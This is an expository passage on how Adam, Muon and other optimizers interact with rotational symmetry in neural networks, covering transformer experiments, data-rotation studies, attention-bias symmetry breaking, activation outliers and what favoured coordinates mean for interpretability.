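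Singh also separated the effect of breaking the symmetry from Adam's other effects. For each row of a factor, he gave all the hidden units the same scale, which restores the rotational symmetry but still lets rows move at different speeds. This reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.461, only about 30% of the way to the 0.201 reached with a single scale for all weights. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from separate scales speeding up weak directions, which also makes Adam fast. Scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

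In another experiment, Singh kept the data and the starting weights fixed and rotated only the hidden units. Four random rotations of each of 12 problems changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size on average, whereas reordering units and flipping signs changed it only by rounding error. But the rotations did not make the recovery systematically better or worse. Normally distributed starting weights have the same distribution in every rotated basis, so choosing a rotation in advance cannot improve Adam's average result.

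### Rotated copies of a transformer

To test attention heads, Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair started with the same weights, except that in one he rotated each head's query and key matrices together. Both models computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order. He left out biases and extra normalization of the queries and keys so that the symmetry would be exact.

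With Adam, the outputs of the two copies differed by about 0.4% after a single step, over 10,000 times the difference for a copy with only tiny random changes to its weights. By the end of training, the query-key products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% on average. Rotating the units cannot explain this, because it would leave the products unchanged. With stochastic gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the copies differed only by amplified rounding errors. With Muon, the copies drifted apart, but no more than a pair with tiny random changes did, so Singh attributes the drift to numerical instability.

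The two Adam-trained copies differed in accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. For a larger model trained on text, the two copies' final losses were 1.579 and 1.585. A researcher who compared one head across the two copies could find different attention patterns caused only by a rotation that did not change the initial function.

### Rotating the data instead

In those experiments, the rotation was inside the network. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the data instead. They used a two-dimensional classification problem in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary between them is bent. Earlier work had shown that a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary with gradient descent, while with Adam it learns a bent one that is closer to the best boundary.

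When DePavia and colleagues rotated all the data by 5.6 degrees, Adam learned a worse straight boundary than gradient descent did. They proved that for any nontrivial rotation, however small, some data distribution produces this reversal with sign descent, a version of Adam without memory that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Their experiments with Adam itself gave similar results.

A short calculation suggests how such a small turn can matter. If the gradient is (1, 0), sign descent moves only the first weight. Turning the gradient by 5.6 degrees gives (0.995, 0.098), and sign descent then moves both weights equally, so the step turns by 45 degrees.

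DePavia and colleagues restored the bent boundary by using the gradients to choose the coordinates. They averaged ggᵀ, where g is the gradient, over many points in weight space and used the eigenvectors of the average as the new axes, much as PCA uses the eigenvectors of the data covariance. These axes rotate with the data, so the learned boundary also rotates and keeps its shape. Adam's advantage on this problem therefore depended on the data happening to line up with the original axes.

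### Breaking attention's symmetry on purpose

Silverstein and colleagues broke the symmetry in the architecture instead of the optimizer. They added a bias b, which training does not adjust, to every query. This adds the term b·k to the score between two tokens, where k is the key. If we rotate the queries and keys, b does not rotate with them, so the score changes. A learned bias would not break the symmetry because it could rotate too.

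A single fixed direction still permits rotations around it, so they drew new biases for each batch of training data. The biases had a mean of 0.5 in every coordinate, but their spread differed between coordinates. They also drew biases for the value vectors, which carry the information a head passes on, in the same way but with a mean of zero in the main comparison. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens.

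| Optimizer | Loss with the symmetry | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

Energy Conserving Descent imitates frictionless motion, and Silverstein and colleagues argue that the symmetry lets it waste energy on rotations that cannot reduce the loss. The three optimizers that at least approximately respect rotation improved, while AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, got worse. This fits the theory, but each figure is the better of only two runs. With a more common activation function, Energy Conserving Descent improved by an average of only 0.03.

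The fixed direction also took on a recognizable role. Because the score passes through an exponential, a key that points along the mean bias gets more attention for every query. In one first-layer head, the keys that pointed most strongly in this direction belonged to words such as "Considering" and "Given", and the keys that pointed most strongly away from it belonged to word fragments such as "oll". Across models, the heads tended to amplify words that begin sentences and suppress encoding errors. The architecture gives this direction a function, so it is reasonable to ask what the direction means. But the mean bias has equal entries, so the direction runs diagonally between the coordinate axes and is not a single unit.

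### Do other optimizers remove the outliers?

The outliers make it harder to store activations with fewer bits. *S2D* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the kurtosis of Adam-trained models grew above 100, while that of models trained with stochastic gradient descent stayed much lower. In other experiments it cites, making Adam's step sizes less dependent on the individual weight reduced the outliers, and rotating the basis removed them without harming performance.

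Muon alone does not solve the problem, even though it respects rotation. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of models with 1.4 billion parameters in which switching from Adam to Muon left too many outliers. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines Muon with other changes, eliminated the extreme outliers, even in a model that size trained on a trillion tokens.

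Part of the explanation may be that models trained with Muon still use Adam for some of their weights. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) examines 28 leading language models and reports that every disclosed pre-training optimizer is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, and that the Muon variants use AdamW for the bias terms. In Singh's transformers, Adam also trained the embeddings, which set each token's initial vector in the residual stream. The weights trained with Adam could make the residual stream favour particular coordinates, even if they are a small part of the network. The comparison of Muon and Adam does not test this explanation, and other mechanisms may also produce outliers.

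### A favoured coordinate need not have a meaning

The evidence that Adam favours certain coordinates concerns their size, which is a poor indicator of what they represent. A coordinate that equals 50 for every token would greatly raise the kurtosis but carry no information about which token the model was processing. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with a different rotation for every layer, and these learned just as well with almost no outliers, so the network does not need outlier coordinates to perform well.

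De Varda and colleagues found that different models' own axes matched only slightly better than randomly rotated ones. This is evidence that Adam's basis does not match natural units of language, since if it did, different models should agree on those units. Adam's remaining symmetry also makes it arbitrary which coordinate becomes an outlier. If all the coordinates start with weights from the same distribution, each is equally likely to become the large one, so we cannot use a finding about coordinate 275 in one model to predict anything about coordinate 275 in another.

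A favoured coordinate can still have a function. *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2-scale transformers* describes a model in which coordinate 275 of the residual stream behaves quite differently from an arbitrary axis. To show that such a coordinate has a meaning, researchers would have to change its value and measure the effect on predictions, then check whether a coordinate with the same role appears in other training runs.
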